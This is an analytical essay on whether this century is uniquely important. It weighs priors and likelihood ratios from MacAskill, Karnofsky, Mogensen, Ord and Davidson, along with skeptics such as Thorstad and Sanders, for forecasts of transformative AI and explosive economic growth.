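In Karnofsky's simple version of the count, humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on whom one counts as human. If the future lasts about as long as the past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. But Karnofsky also thinks civilisation could last for billions of years, which would mean tens of millions of centuries and a prior below 1 in 10 million.

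### MacAskill's count of people

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live "during the hinge of history", but never argued for the claim at length. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill tried to make it exact enough to test. He measures a time's influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He wanted to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. At a 5% return, savings grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so saving looks better unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

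On this definition, knowledge matters as much as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. The hinge claim then becomes that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, a principle due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It tells people to reason as if someone had drawn them at random from all the observers in their reference class. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so before hearing any of their jokes, a Scot should put the chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. In general,

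prior of being among the m most influential of n people = m / n

MacAskill estimates that if people settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, with a population like Earth's around each, a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. A person's prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be 1 in 100 million.

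Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill estimates that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments that this century will settle the future are informal, concern events that have not happened, and have had few outside critics. He doubts that they can provide evidence millions of times stronger than a good trial does.

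He also finds the hinge claim "fishy", meaning that a less flattering explanation is available. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, people should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Someone who seems to be living at the most important moment in history should likewise suspect their own reasoning. Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, made a similar claim when he told his ruler that the chance to crush his rivals was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

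An earlier version of the paper, MacAskill's 2019 blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, quantifies this suspicion. The Reformation, the two world wars and the births of several religions must have looked decisive to people at the time. If even one ordinary century in a hundred produces such convincing signs, seeing them favors the view that a century is special by a likelihood ratio of at most 100.

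This argument is better than the comparison with medical trials because it explains why there should be a limit to how strong the evidence can be. But that limit applies to a general impression of living at a turning point, not to a growth rate that no century before the nineteenth had.

### Why growth did not persuade him

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a given sum is a far larger share of the economy than it would be in a civilisation spread across the stars. People can also reach almost anyone instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other solar system would take years. He thinks this should move the estimate far from the prior. But humanity may stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and every century in that time would share the advantage.

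He considers fast growth the strongest argument for the hinge claim. If a few technologies will determine the long-run future, a period of rapid progress is more likely to contain one of them, because more is invented per century. Such rapid growth also can't last in a finite galaxy. So even someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so that include the present.

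He stops there mainly because growth distinguishes the present from the distant past and the distant future, but not from the next few centuries. His 10%, spread evenly over 100 centuries, comes to 0.1% for each. He adds that rapid change makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces what altruists can achieve. That counts against the hinge claim as he defines it, but a century in which planning is difficult could still be the decisive one.

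In the blog post, MacAskill put his final estimate between 0.1% and 1%, which he said "feels very made-up and very unstable". His prior there was 1 in a million for a century, so earliness, growth and similar considerations must together have had a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. A commenter, Greg Lewis, questioned this kind of gap. If informal considerations like these can have a likelihood ratio in the thousands, it is hard to insist that informal arguments about AI must have one below 100.

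### Mogensen's correction

Andreas Mogensen objected that MacAskill had replaced Parfit's claim with a different one. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it, while MacAskill's version assumes a vast future. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would also know that extinction was not coming soon, so preventing it would no longer be urgent.

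The natural repair is to claim only that the expected number of future people is vast. But the prior then changes. Let N be the number of people living now or later, in millions. Self-sampling gives a probability of 1/N for each possible value of N, and the prior is the average of those probabilities:

prior = E(1/N), not 1/E(N)

Here E means the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. Suppose that in the other 90% of cases a trillion trillion people live. The two formulas then give very different answers:

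- Dividing 1 by the expected N gives about one in a million trillion, because the huge population dominates the average.
- Under early extinction, a million people out of 7.7 billion is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by the 10% chance of that case gives 1 in 77,000, and the long future adds almost nothing.

The correct prior is more than ten trillion times the other figure, because small populations have the most effect on the average of 1/N, and large ones on the average of N.

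But almost all of the 1 in 77,000 comes from the case in which humanity dies out. If humanity survives, the prior is still one in a million trillion, and MacAskill defined his claim to cover only that case. He also corrected the blog post in 2020 to say that his prior was conditional on how long civilisation lasts. Mogensen's reply therefore defends the claim that we live at a uniquely dangerous time, but it gives little support to the claim that this century will shape a very long future.

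If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10% chance that it is the most important one remaining, because no others would follow it. The 10% still has to come from evidence about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. The corrected formula only prevents a hypothetical future population from outweighing that evidence.

### What an early position changes

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that anyone who accepts that we live early in a long history has already accepted nearly all of the coincidence, because being important adds little to the improbability of being early. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the prior probability of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 10 trillion. Suppose about a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today. Then, if this is the most important century, living in it is only about ten times as surprising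 as living so early.

Shlegeris also thought there were ordinary reasons to expect early times to matter. A small population on one planet can die out, while settlements around distant stars may be too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. People may also invent dangerous technologies before they invent protection against them.

He concluded that a person who takes the random draw seriously should mainly doubt that we are early. Perhaps the future is short, or we live in a computer simulation of an early period. The first possibility leads to the Doomsday argument. The probability of being among the first 100 billion people is one half if only 200 billion will ever live, and much lower if the total is far larger, so our early position looks like strong evidence for a short future. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by accepting the self-indication assumption, which cancels the effect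 by giving more prior weight to worlds with more observers. He also replied to Shlegeris that this might not be the most influential time for many reasons, such as that we know too little or have the wrong values, and that it was odd to put almost all the weight on one of them.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, argued against the uniform prior. Extinction can happen only once, and so can a permanent lock-in of values, in which whoever holds power fixes the aims of all later generations. When an early event rules out later ones, the prior should fall over time. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has not happened in n periods has about a 1/n chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,000 for this one. Ord preferred to count lives, and he estimated that a twentieth of everyone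 who has ever lived is alive now, which gives about 5%. A variant of the rule halves both figures.

MacAskill objected that the answer depends heavily on when the count begins. He added that, by the same rule, the first person ever born should have been 50% confident of being the strongest who would ever live. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for superlatives like strength, where an early case does not block later ones. His reply answers the second objection but not the first. Counting lives instead of centuries also changes the result a hundredfold, which is another reason not to rely on Ord's 5%. The gap between counting centuries and counting doublings was a similar reason for caution about the growth record.

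Karnofsky's argument is simpler. He thinks it reasonable to expect that people will launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that they will do so in the next 100 centuries. Either way, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. Spreading MacAskill's 10% over 10,000 years gives the same figure, so the two are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest.

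### The burden that remains

Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%, depending on how one defines it. He says that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times too low, "so there's still a burden of proof". Starting from 1 in 1,000, reaching 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 176, and reaching 30% requires 428. The table compares these ratios with those required under other assumptions.

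| Assumption about the most important century | Prior for this century | Ratio needed for 15% | Ratio needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Karnofsky's estimate from our early position | 1 in 1,000 | 176 | 428 |
| Certain to be one of the next 80 | 1.25% | 14 | 34 |
| 10% likely to be one of the next five | 2% | 9 | 21 |
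| Certain to be one of the next five | 20% | none | 1.7 |

Karnofsky cites the growth record only after reaching 1 in 1,000, as a further reason to think this century is unusual. The last three rows show how much it could add. Even if the most important century had to be one of the 80 or so in which physical limits allow growth like today's, the prior would rise only to 1.25%. A much shorter period of fast growth would raise it far more, but only if the most important century has to be a fast-growing one, and the growth record doesn't guarantee that.

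Karnofsky supports his 1 in 1,000 partly by noting that people went from the first civilisations to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years, which is already evidence of rapid progress. Anyone who multiplies the figure again because progress has been rapid risks counting the same facts twice, and has to show that the growth record adds something new.

He also objects to demanding overwhelming evidence for any claim that sounds this grand. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a way of reasoning that would reliably convince them that they don't deserves suspicion. But a rule that gives the wrong answer in one century out of ten million and works well in the rest isn't obviously bad. It becomes bad when people stick to it despite good evidence, and such evidence could plausibly reach a likelihood ratio of 176, though not 10 million.

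### If every view of the future is strange

Karnofsky's best-known answer to the doubt from counting is that every view of humanity's place in time is strange. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he compares his view with two alternatives. In one, the "conservative" view, people still eventually settle the galaxy, but it takes 500 years, or even 100,000. On a timeline of billions of years, that delay is less than a pixel wide, so we would still be among the very first of an enormous number of people.

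The "skeptical" view is that our descendants will never settle the galaxy. Space settlement may be impossible, nobody may want it, or humanity may destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives these and similar possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but thinks it would take strange confidence to call them overwhelmingly likely. He traces the strangeness to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why the galaxy looks empty when intelligent life could have begun around so many stars. In his reading, the best available analysis suggests that intelligent life is extremely rare. The hardest steps towards a settled galaxy may therefore already be behind us.

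The argument works against a conservative who dismisses Karnofsky's view merely because it puts us at a remarkable point in history, since the conservative's own view does too. But the argument doesn't show that the remarkable events will come this century. People would find themselves early in an empty galaxy whether settlement began in 80 years or in 80,000, so that observation barely favors one date over the other. The gap between the dates is too small to see on the chart only because the chart covers so much time. For a forecast about 2100, the dispute is over whether the events will come this century or in the next thousand centuries, and Karnofsky grants that the conservative view is less urgent for people alive today.

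It is less effective against the skeptic. A species that stays on its planet and eventually dies out has no special place in the history of the galaxy, so only the skeptic's confidence can be called strange. Karnofsky's own figures also cast doubt on one of his two routes to 1 in 1,000, which assumes that a launch will happen within 1,000 centuries. If there is a better than even chance that no launch ever happens, the prior falls below 1 in 2,000, and the ratio needed is at least 353 to reach 15% and at least 857 to reach 30%. His other route, which assumes a 10% chance of a launch over the next 100 centuries, avoids the problem because it already allows for a large chance that no launch happens.

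### Transformative AI in an ordinary century

Most of this argument is about whether one century is unique, but transformative AI could arrive in a century that isn't. Karnofsky estimates the two separately. He gives transformative AI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. If it does, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in events. If that happens too, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the lower figures gives one-third for the first two steps and one-sixth for all three, which is roughly where his 15–30% comes from. On those figures, humans remain the main force in half of the futures with transformative AI.

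The prior should differ accordingly. Changes on the scale of farming and industry have a base rate of 2% a century, twenty times Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000 for the most important century. A prior for AI itself also has to reflect how long people have been trying to build it, which a count of centuries leaves out.

MacAskill's definition of influence depends on what people know and can change. AI could therefore transform the world this century without making anyone now alive unusually influential, because there may be nobody who understands it well enough to steer it.

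The doubt from counting applies in full to one forecast about AI. MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that a machine could improve itself far beyond human ability within days or weeks, after which its goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would determine the rest of history. On that view, the century in which this happens is the most important ever, so anyone who finds that conclusion incredible has to doubt the forecast. Someone who expects AI to resemble steam power on a larger scale doesn't have to doubt their forecast for this reason.

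### What MacAskill says now

MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's 2022 book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, already read him as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill attributed the change to an informal comparison of two ways of forecasting. One assumes that broad trends will continue and that the present is probably not special. The other starts from how particular things work, such as the exponential spread of a virus. He judged that the second had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had made the comparison more formally, and he noted that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) do not share many of his current views.

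He also said that the evidence about AI was far better than in 2017, because researchers could now measure the growth in computing power and test models on machine-learning research. He considered the next five to ten years special because investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. His paper with Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

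In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, another 2025 paper, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. The expected reductions over all future centuries can't add up to more than the whole, so at most two others could settle as much. His estimate is far higher than one in a million, although it measures how much gets settled, not how much good a donor can do. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he is not very confident that the events he has in mind will occur.

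He had known about the growth record all along. In 2019 it was one of several considerations that together brought his estimate to between 0.1% and 1%. He says he later raised it further because of newer evidence about AI and the track record of the people forecasting it.

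## Whether unusual growth shifts the burden of proof or widens uncertainty

Evidence can remove someone's reason for doubting a claim without giving them a reason to believe it. Suppose a customer in a shop concludes that a vase is red because it looks red. If the potter tells her it is white, she has a reason to think her conclusion false, which the philosopher John Pollock called a rebutting defeater. If she notices instead that a red lamp is shining on the vase, she has what he called an undercutting defeater. She loses her reason for thinking the vase red but gains no reason to think it white, because a red vase would also look red under the lamp.

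Some people doubt that AI will transform the world by 2100 because growth has been steady for as long as anyone can remember, so it will probably stay steady. But two centuries of fairly steady growth, out of about 120 since farming began, are a poor sample of how economies behave. This means the doubters can't rely on the recent record, but showing that their conclusion is wrong would take evidence that growth probably will change this century.

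Karnofsky came close to saying this when he replied to a reader who complained that he had ignored the strongest arguments against a growth explosion. He said that economic trends alone would lead him to put the probability of an explosion this century well below 50%, perhaps at 5–10%, and that his higher estimate came mainly from evidence about AI. He was using the growth record to argue that economics doesn't count heavily against separate estimates of when AI will arrive. Moving from 5–10% to even odds would require evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio between 9 and 19.

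After noticing the lamp, the customer has to rely on what she knew about the shop's vases before she looked. Similarly, a doubter who gives up the argument from steady growth has to rely on his other beliefs, which may still count against transformative AI. He may think that AI research has gone badly, or prefer one of the lower base rates for past accelerations.

### An example with three futures

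A made-up example shows when the growth record is a positive reason to expect transformative AI. Before considering growth, someone gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving this century, a 20% chance of arriving soon after, and a 70% chance of never arriving. She then estimates how probable today's unusual growth would be in each case. She says 90% for both futures with transformative AI, because a society about to build it has almost certainly been through something like the Industrial Revolution. She says 30% for the future without it, because in many such worlds technology never advances very far.

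| Future | Prior | Probability of unusual growth | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI this century | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18.75% |
| AI soon after | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 37.5% |
| Never | 70% | 0.3 | 0.21 | 43.75% |

Each posterior is the product in that row divided by 0.48, the sum of the three products. The chance of transformative AI this century has risen from 10% to about 19%, so here the growth record supports the claim.

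All of that support comes from the 0.3. If she thinks unusual growth is just as probable in a world that never builds transformative AI, she should enter 0.9 in all three rows. Every prior is then multiplied by the same number, so the posteriors equal the priors. There is a good case for doing this, because steam engines, artificial fertiliser and antibiotics would work equally well in a world where nobody could ever build a machine that does most human work.

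She already knew that her civilisation had developed computers, so the fact that some civilisations never do may not justify a lower number. If her 70% for "never" took this into account, she has already ruled out the worlds in which technology never advanced, and using 0.3 would count the same fact twice.

There is also a limit to how far growth could raise her estimate. Even if the record ruled out "never" altogether, the chance of transformative AI this century would be only one in three, because "soon after" began twice as probable as "this century" and predicts today's growth equally well. As MacAskill argued, unusual growth distinguishes our century from ones like the eleventh, but not from the next one. If growth continues at 2 or 3% a year, people in 2150 will be able to cite unusual growth with as much justification.

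### Growth that might change in any direction

The doubter may instead hold a view about growth in general. Suppose he is 90% confident that the economy will keep growing steadily. He gives the other 10% to a world in which growth regimes change from time to time, with a one-in-five chance of a change to explosive growth this century. His probability of explosive growth is then

0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

Now he studies the long record and decides that steady growth and changing regimes are equally credible. His probability rises fivefold, to 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, though he has learned nothing about AI and nothing that favours an upward change over any other.

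The other ways present growth could end become more probable by the same factor. Suppose that in the world of changing regimes there is also a 40% chance of stagnation this century, a 10% chance of collapse, and a 30% chance that growth happens to stay near its present rate.

| Outcome by 2100 | With 10% credence in changing regimes | With 50% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth near today's rate | 93% | 65% |
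| Stagnation | 4% | 20% |
| Explosive growth | 2% | 10% |
| Collapse | 1% | 5% |

Stagnation is twice as probable as explosive growth in both columns. The doubter has become less sure of the future but no more inclined to expect explosive growth rather than stagnation. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about growth in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, writing that "the possibilities for long-run growth are wide open" and that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible.

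Widening the range of futures shifts the burden of proof. If the probability of explosive growth rises from 2% to 10%, the likelihood ratio needed to bring it to even odds falls from 49 to 9. But the ratio needed for stagnation also falls, from 24 to 4, and the burden gets heavier for anyone who confidently expects growth to stay as it is. Someone who cites the record in favour of an explosion, without giving stagnation the same benefit, is using it selectively.

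It is harder to say how far the doubter should move. Going from 10% to 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The long record contradicts the belief that growth has always been steady, but a careful doubter believes only that industrial economies grow steadily. The centuries before 1800 can't test that belief because they contain no industrial economies. If growth rose once and for all around the Industrial Revolution, the long record would look just as it does. Evidence from the industrial period is more relevant but mixed, since world growth rose until about the 1960s and has slowed since. Moving to 50% because of the long record alone therefore seems too large a change, though some move is reasonable.

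### A prior from the history of AI research

A forecaster can also start from how long people have been trying to build advanced AI, rather than from economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year this person learns how many researchers have worked on AI, how much computing power they have used, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what this person should expect in 2021.

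Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord also used, gives a simple answer. In its exact form, after n failures, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. If each of the 64 years that Davidson counted is one attempt, the chance is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036. He rejected this figure because the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research projects rarely go that well.

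He therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower chance of success in the first year, 1 in N. In his preferred version of the rule, the forecast after n years of failure works out as

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

His central value for N was 300. With n = 64 and m = 16, that gives 16/379, or 4.2% by 2036. The result depends heavily on N, rising to 8.9% if N is 100 and falling to 1.5% if N is 1,000.

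To choose it, Davidson looked at four reference classes, and he called his arguments from all of them fairly weak. The most relevant, in his view, was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. The least relevant was famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 each year. He also considered how many transformative technologies people are trying to build at once, since a method that predicted success for most of them would be too generous.

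The remaining class was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed there had been two such transformations, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. He concluded that the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1 in 130, because AGI must be less likely than a transformation of any kind. The record of past transformations therefore set an upper limit on his prior but gave him no reason to raise it.

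Counting attempts by calendar time probably understates how much effort lies ahead, because the number of researchers and the computing power they use have both been growing quickly. With the same central assumptions, counting researchers' time raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%. Davidson gave each of the three methods a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures so far, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

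Economic growth matters a great deal in answering the objection that the count should start in 5000 BC, because people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. With about 7,000 years of failure and N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.22%. Davidson answers that an ancient year saw far less technological progress than a modern one and should count for less. If each year counts in proportion to its economic growth, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 is equivalent to 220 modern years, and the chance rises to 2.7%. Weighting years by growth raises the estimate twelvefold, but only because it distinguishes modern years from ancient ones, and it gives no reason to favour this century over the next.

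The method leaves out what many people would consider the most important evidence, which is how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are advancing. Davidson thought this made its forecasts for the next few years too high, since the AI systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. But AI could transform the world without being able to do every cognitive task, so the prior for transformative AI should be somewhat higher than the prior for AGI.

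### From Davidson's prior to Karnofsky's forecast

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Comparing these forecasts with Davidson's prior shows how much they depend on the other evidence.

| Date | Davidson's prior (2021) | Karnofsky's forecast (2021) | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | over 10% | over 1.3 |
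| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about two-thirds | about 8 |

For 2100, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a factor of 8. The factor would be 38 with Davidson's lowest prior, 5%, and a little under 4 with his highest, 35%. Karnofsky was therefore right that anyone who starts from this prior faces no enormous burden of proof. Even 38 is well short of 100, the ratio that statisticians call decisive.

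But the burden of proof is this light mainly because AI research is young. Karnofsky points out that if people had been trying and failing to build AGI for thousands of years, the odds of success in the next few decades would be low. They had been trying for only about 65 years, so the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. This argument doesn't depend on modern growth being unusual, since it would work equally well if the world economy had grown at 3% a year since the Bronze Age.

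These figures show what the argument required in 2021, when Karnofsky made it, and leave out all the evidence from AI systems built since. Karnofsky explains in *AI Timelines* that he relied at the time mainly on a survey of AI researchers and an estimate of what it would cost to train an AI model as large as a human brain.

### What "extraordinary" means

Skeptics often reply that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. Such a claim needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. Defenders of transformative AI have no reason to reject this principle, but they disagree with skeptics about which claims have a low prior.

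In ordinary speech, "extraordinary" also means unlike what people are used to, and the argument from unusual growth can confuse the two meanings. The modern economy is extraordinary in the ordinary sense because it is unlike most of the past, but that doesn't settle whether transformative AI is extraordinary in Thorstad's sense. A total solar eclipse is unlike a normal afternoon, yet astronomers can predict the next one with near certainty. Twenty heads in a row requires only normal coin tosses, but has a chance of about one in a million. The growth record helps answer people who think a great change is improbable only because it would be unfamiliar, but it does little to answer those who have other reasons for their low prior.

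Thorstad also says that strong evidence for very fast growth in machine intelligence must do more than show that such growth is physically possible, that existing evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. By that standard, an argument that only undercuts a doubt is not enough.

However, his standard applies to a much bolder claim than the arrival of transformative AI, so someone could accept his whole paper and still expect AI to have as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. As he describes it, the singularity hypothesis holds that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they surpass humans in intelligence by about as much as humans surpass mice. In one model by Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake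 of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. He also says that weaker claims about AI and the economy deserve serious consideration, though he finds them highly contentious.

Thorstad also offers rebutting evidence, arguing that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. These figures give a positive reason to expect slower progress, which a chart of past growth does not remove. But they do not rule out faster growth, because growth models with falling returns to research still predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour.

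*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, replies to recent philosophical criticism of the hypothesis. It argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong version and much easier to defend. Retreating to a weaker claim is a legitimate way to lighten the burden of proof, because a weaker claim has a higher prior. For the strong version, the paper offers empirical evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model, which is closer to the kind of support Thorstad asks for.

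### Who has to make the case

Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI who has won prizes in forecasting contests, thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a break with precedent. Writing about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, he observed that nobody has ever built AGI and that no technology has ever wiped out the human species. A skeptic can point to this record, but someone who expects the future to be different has to offer a convincing model or set of principles that explains why.

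The argument from unusual growth partly answers this, because it shows that unprecedented things have happened before. But each item on Sanders's list concerns a particular thing that has never happened, and other unprecedented events raise the probability of any one of them only slightly. He is right that a forecast of transformative AI needs to explain how it would come about. His list is less useful for deciding how strong that explanation has to be, since anything that has ever happened could have been on such a list before it first happened.

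An account of this kind can also lead to a very low estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in an Open Philanthropy contest for arguments about the arrival of AGI. The judges' own estimates for 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the forecast into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

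| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
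| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Raising that to even odds would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250. The five technical steps alone multiply to about 1%, so the possible derailments have a fairly small effect. The lowest figure, 16%, is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and expected its cost-efficiency to improve by a factor of no more than about 100 within 15 years. They were very unsure how much computation AGI would need.

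Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. A forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic about each step will therefore be far too pessimistic about the result. They say they guarded against this by making each estimate conditional on the earlier successes, and by choosing steps general enough to cover different routes to AGI. Readers can reasonably doubt whether anyone makes such conditional estimates well ten times in a row, since it is hard to imagine a world that has solved the first five problems and judge the sixth from there.

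Their definition is also strict. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work for no more than it costs to have humans do it, and companies must already have deployed it at scale. An AI system that was smarter than any person but cost thousands of dollars an hour would not count, even though it might change the world a great deal.

Sanders says that he and Allyn-Feuer estimated a 41% chance by 2100, and that he himself guessed 3% by 2053. Their figure for 2100 is twice Davidson's prior, and a likelihood ratio of just under 3 would raise it to Karnofsky's two-thirds. So these skeptics disagree with Karnofsky much more about the next few decades than about the century. The growth record doesn't help settle the near-term disagreement, because the price of computing in 2043 depends on chips and factories, not on how fast economies grew before 1800.

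### Doubts that would mislead people in a decisive century

Karnofsky's objection to reasoning that would mislead people in a decisive century also applies to two common rules, which are to reject any claim that sounds wild and to reject any claim that lacks an established expert consensus. He adds in a footnote that overwhelming evidence would still persuade people who follow these rules, but that nobody should assume such evidence will always be available when needed.

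In *AI Timelines* he applies this to a skeptic who finds the arguments plausible but thinks the group discussing them is too small and too alike. This skeptic wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. Karnofsky has sometimes shared the worry about a small group. But a new field could take decades to form, and he thinks critics are more likely to appear if the idea becomes better known. He compares the demand for consensus to the standard that GiveWell, a charity evaluator where he used to work, sets for its top charities. GiveWell looks for randomised trials, and he agreed with people who told him that this could exclude some of the best opportunities to do good.

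His own prior is that one century in 1,000 is the decisive one. To test the objection with more invented numbers, suppose that convincing signs appear in 90% of decisive centuries and 1% of others, and that people who see them believe their century is decisive. Out of 1,000 centuries, people will wrongly believe this in about ten and rightly believe it in about one, so anyone who finds the signs convincing has only about an 8% chance of being right.

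People could demand stronger signs that appear in only one ordinary century in 10,000. If half of all decisive centuries produce signs that strong, people who believe them will be right about 83% of the time. But people in the other half will not realise that their century is decisive. A rule that avoids more false alarms usually misses more real cases, and Karnofsky is right that skeptics tend to count only the false alarms.

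His objection is about the consequences of being wrong, which don't change how probable something is. He defends it in those terms, arguing that people should accept a chance of fooling themselves if that lets them act well when the stakes are highest. If missing a decisive century would be a disaster and preparing for one takes fairly few resources, an 8% chance is a good reason to prepare. The objection therefore works against someone who refuses to act before there is proof or consensus, but it doesn't support a forecast of two-thirds.

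### Failed predictions about AI

Karnofsky accepts that most people who have claimed that their cause will decide the world's future must have been wrong. One of his readers compared forecasts of transformative AI to those of religious movements that expected an unseen force to sweep society away. Karnofsky replies that readers should judge whether the arguments are better this time.

For AI in particular, he relies on his colleague Muehlhauser's (2016) study of old predictions. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field, tracked down many of the original statements, and concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of the predictions were as bad as their reputation. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems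 of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon is often quoted as saying in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in many jobs, including services that depend on face-to-face contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which Minsky vehemently denied having said. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and said a robot could roam the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

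According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 talked about expecting human-level AI in the medium term. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly for expert systems, programs that did one narrow job such as configuring computer orders. One such program was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a widely used collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A long list of failed predictions may therefore contain only a few independent mistakes.

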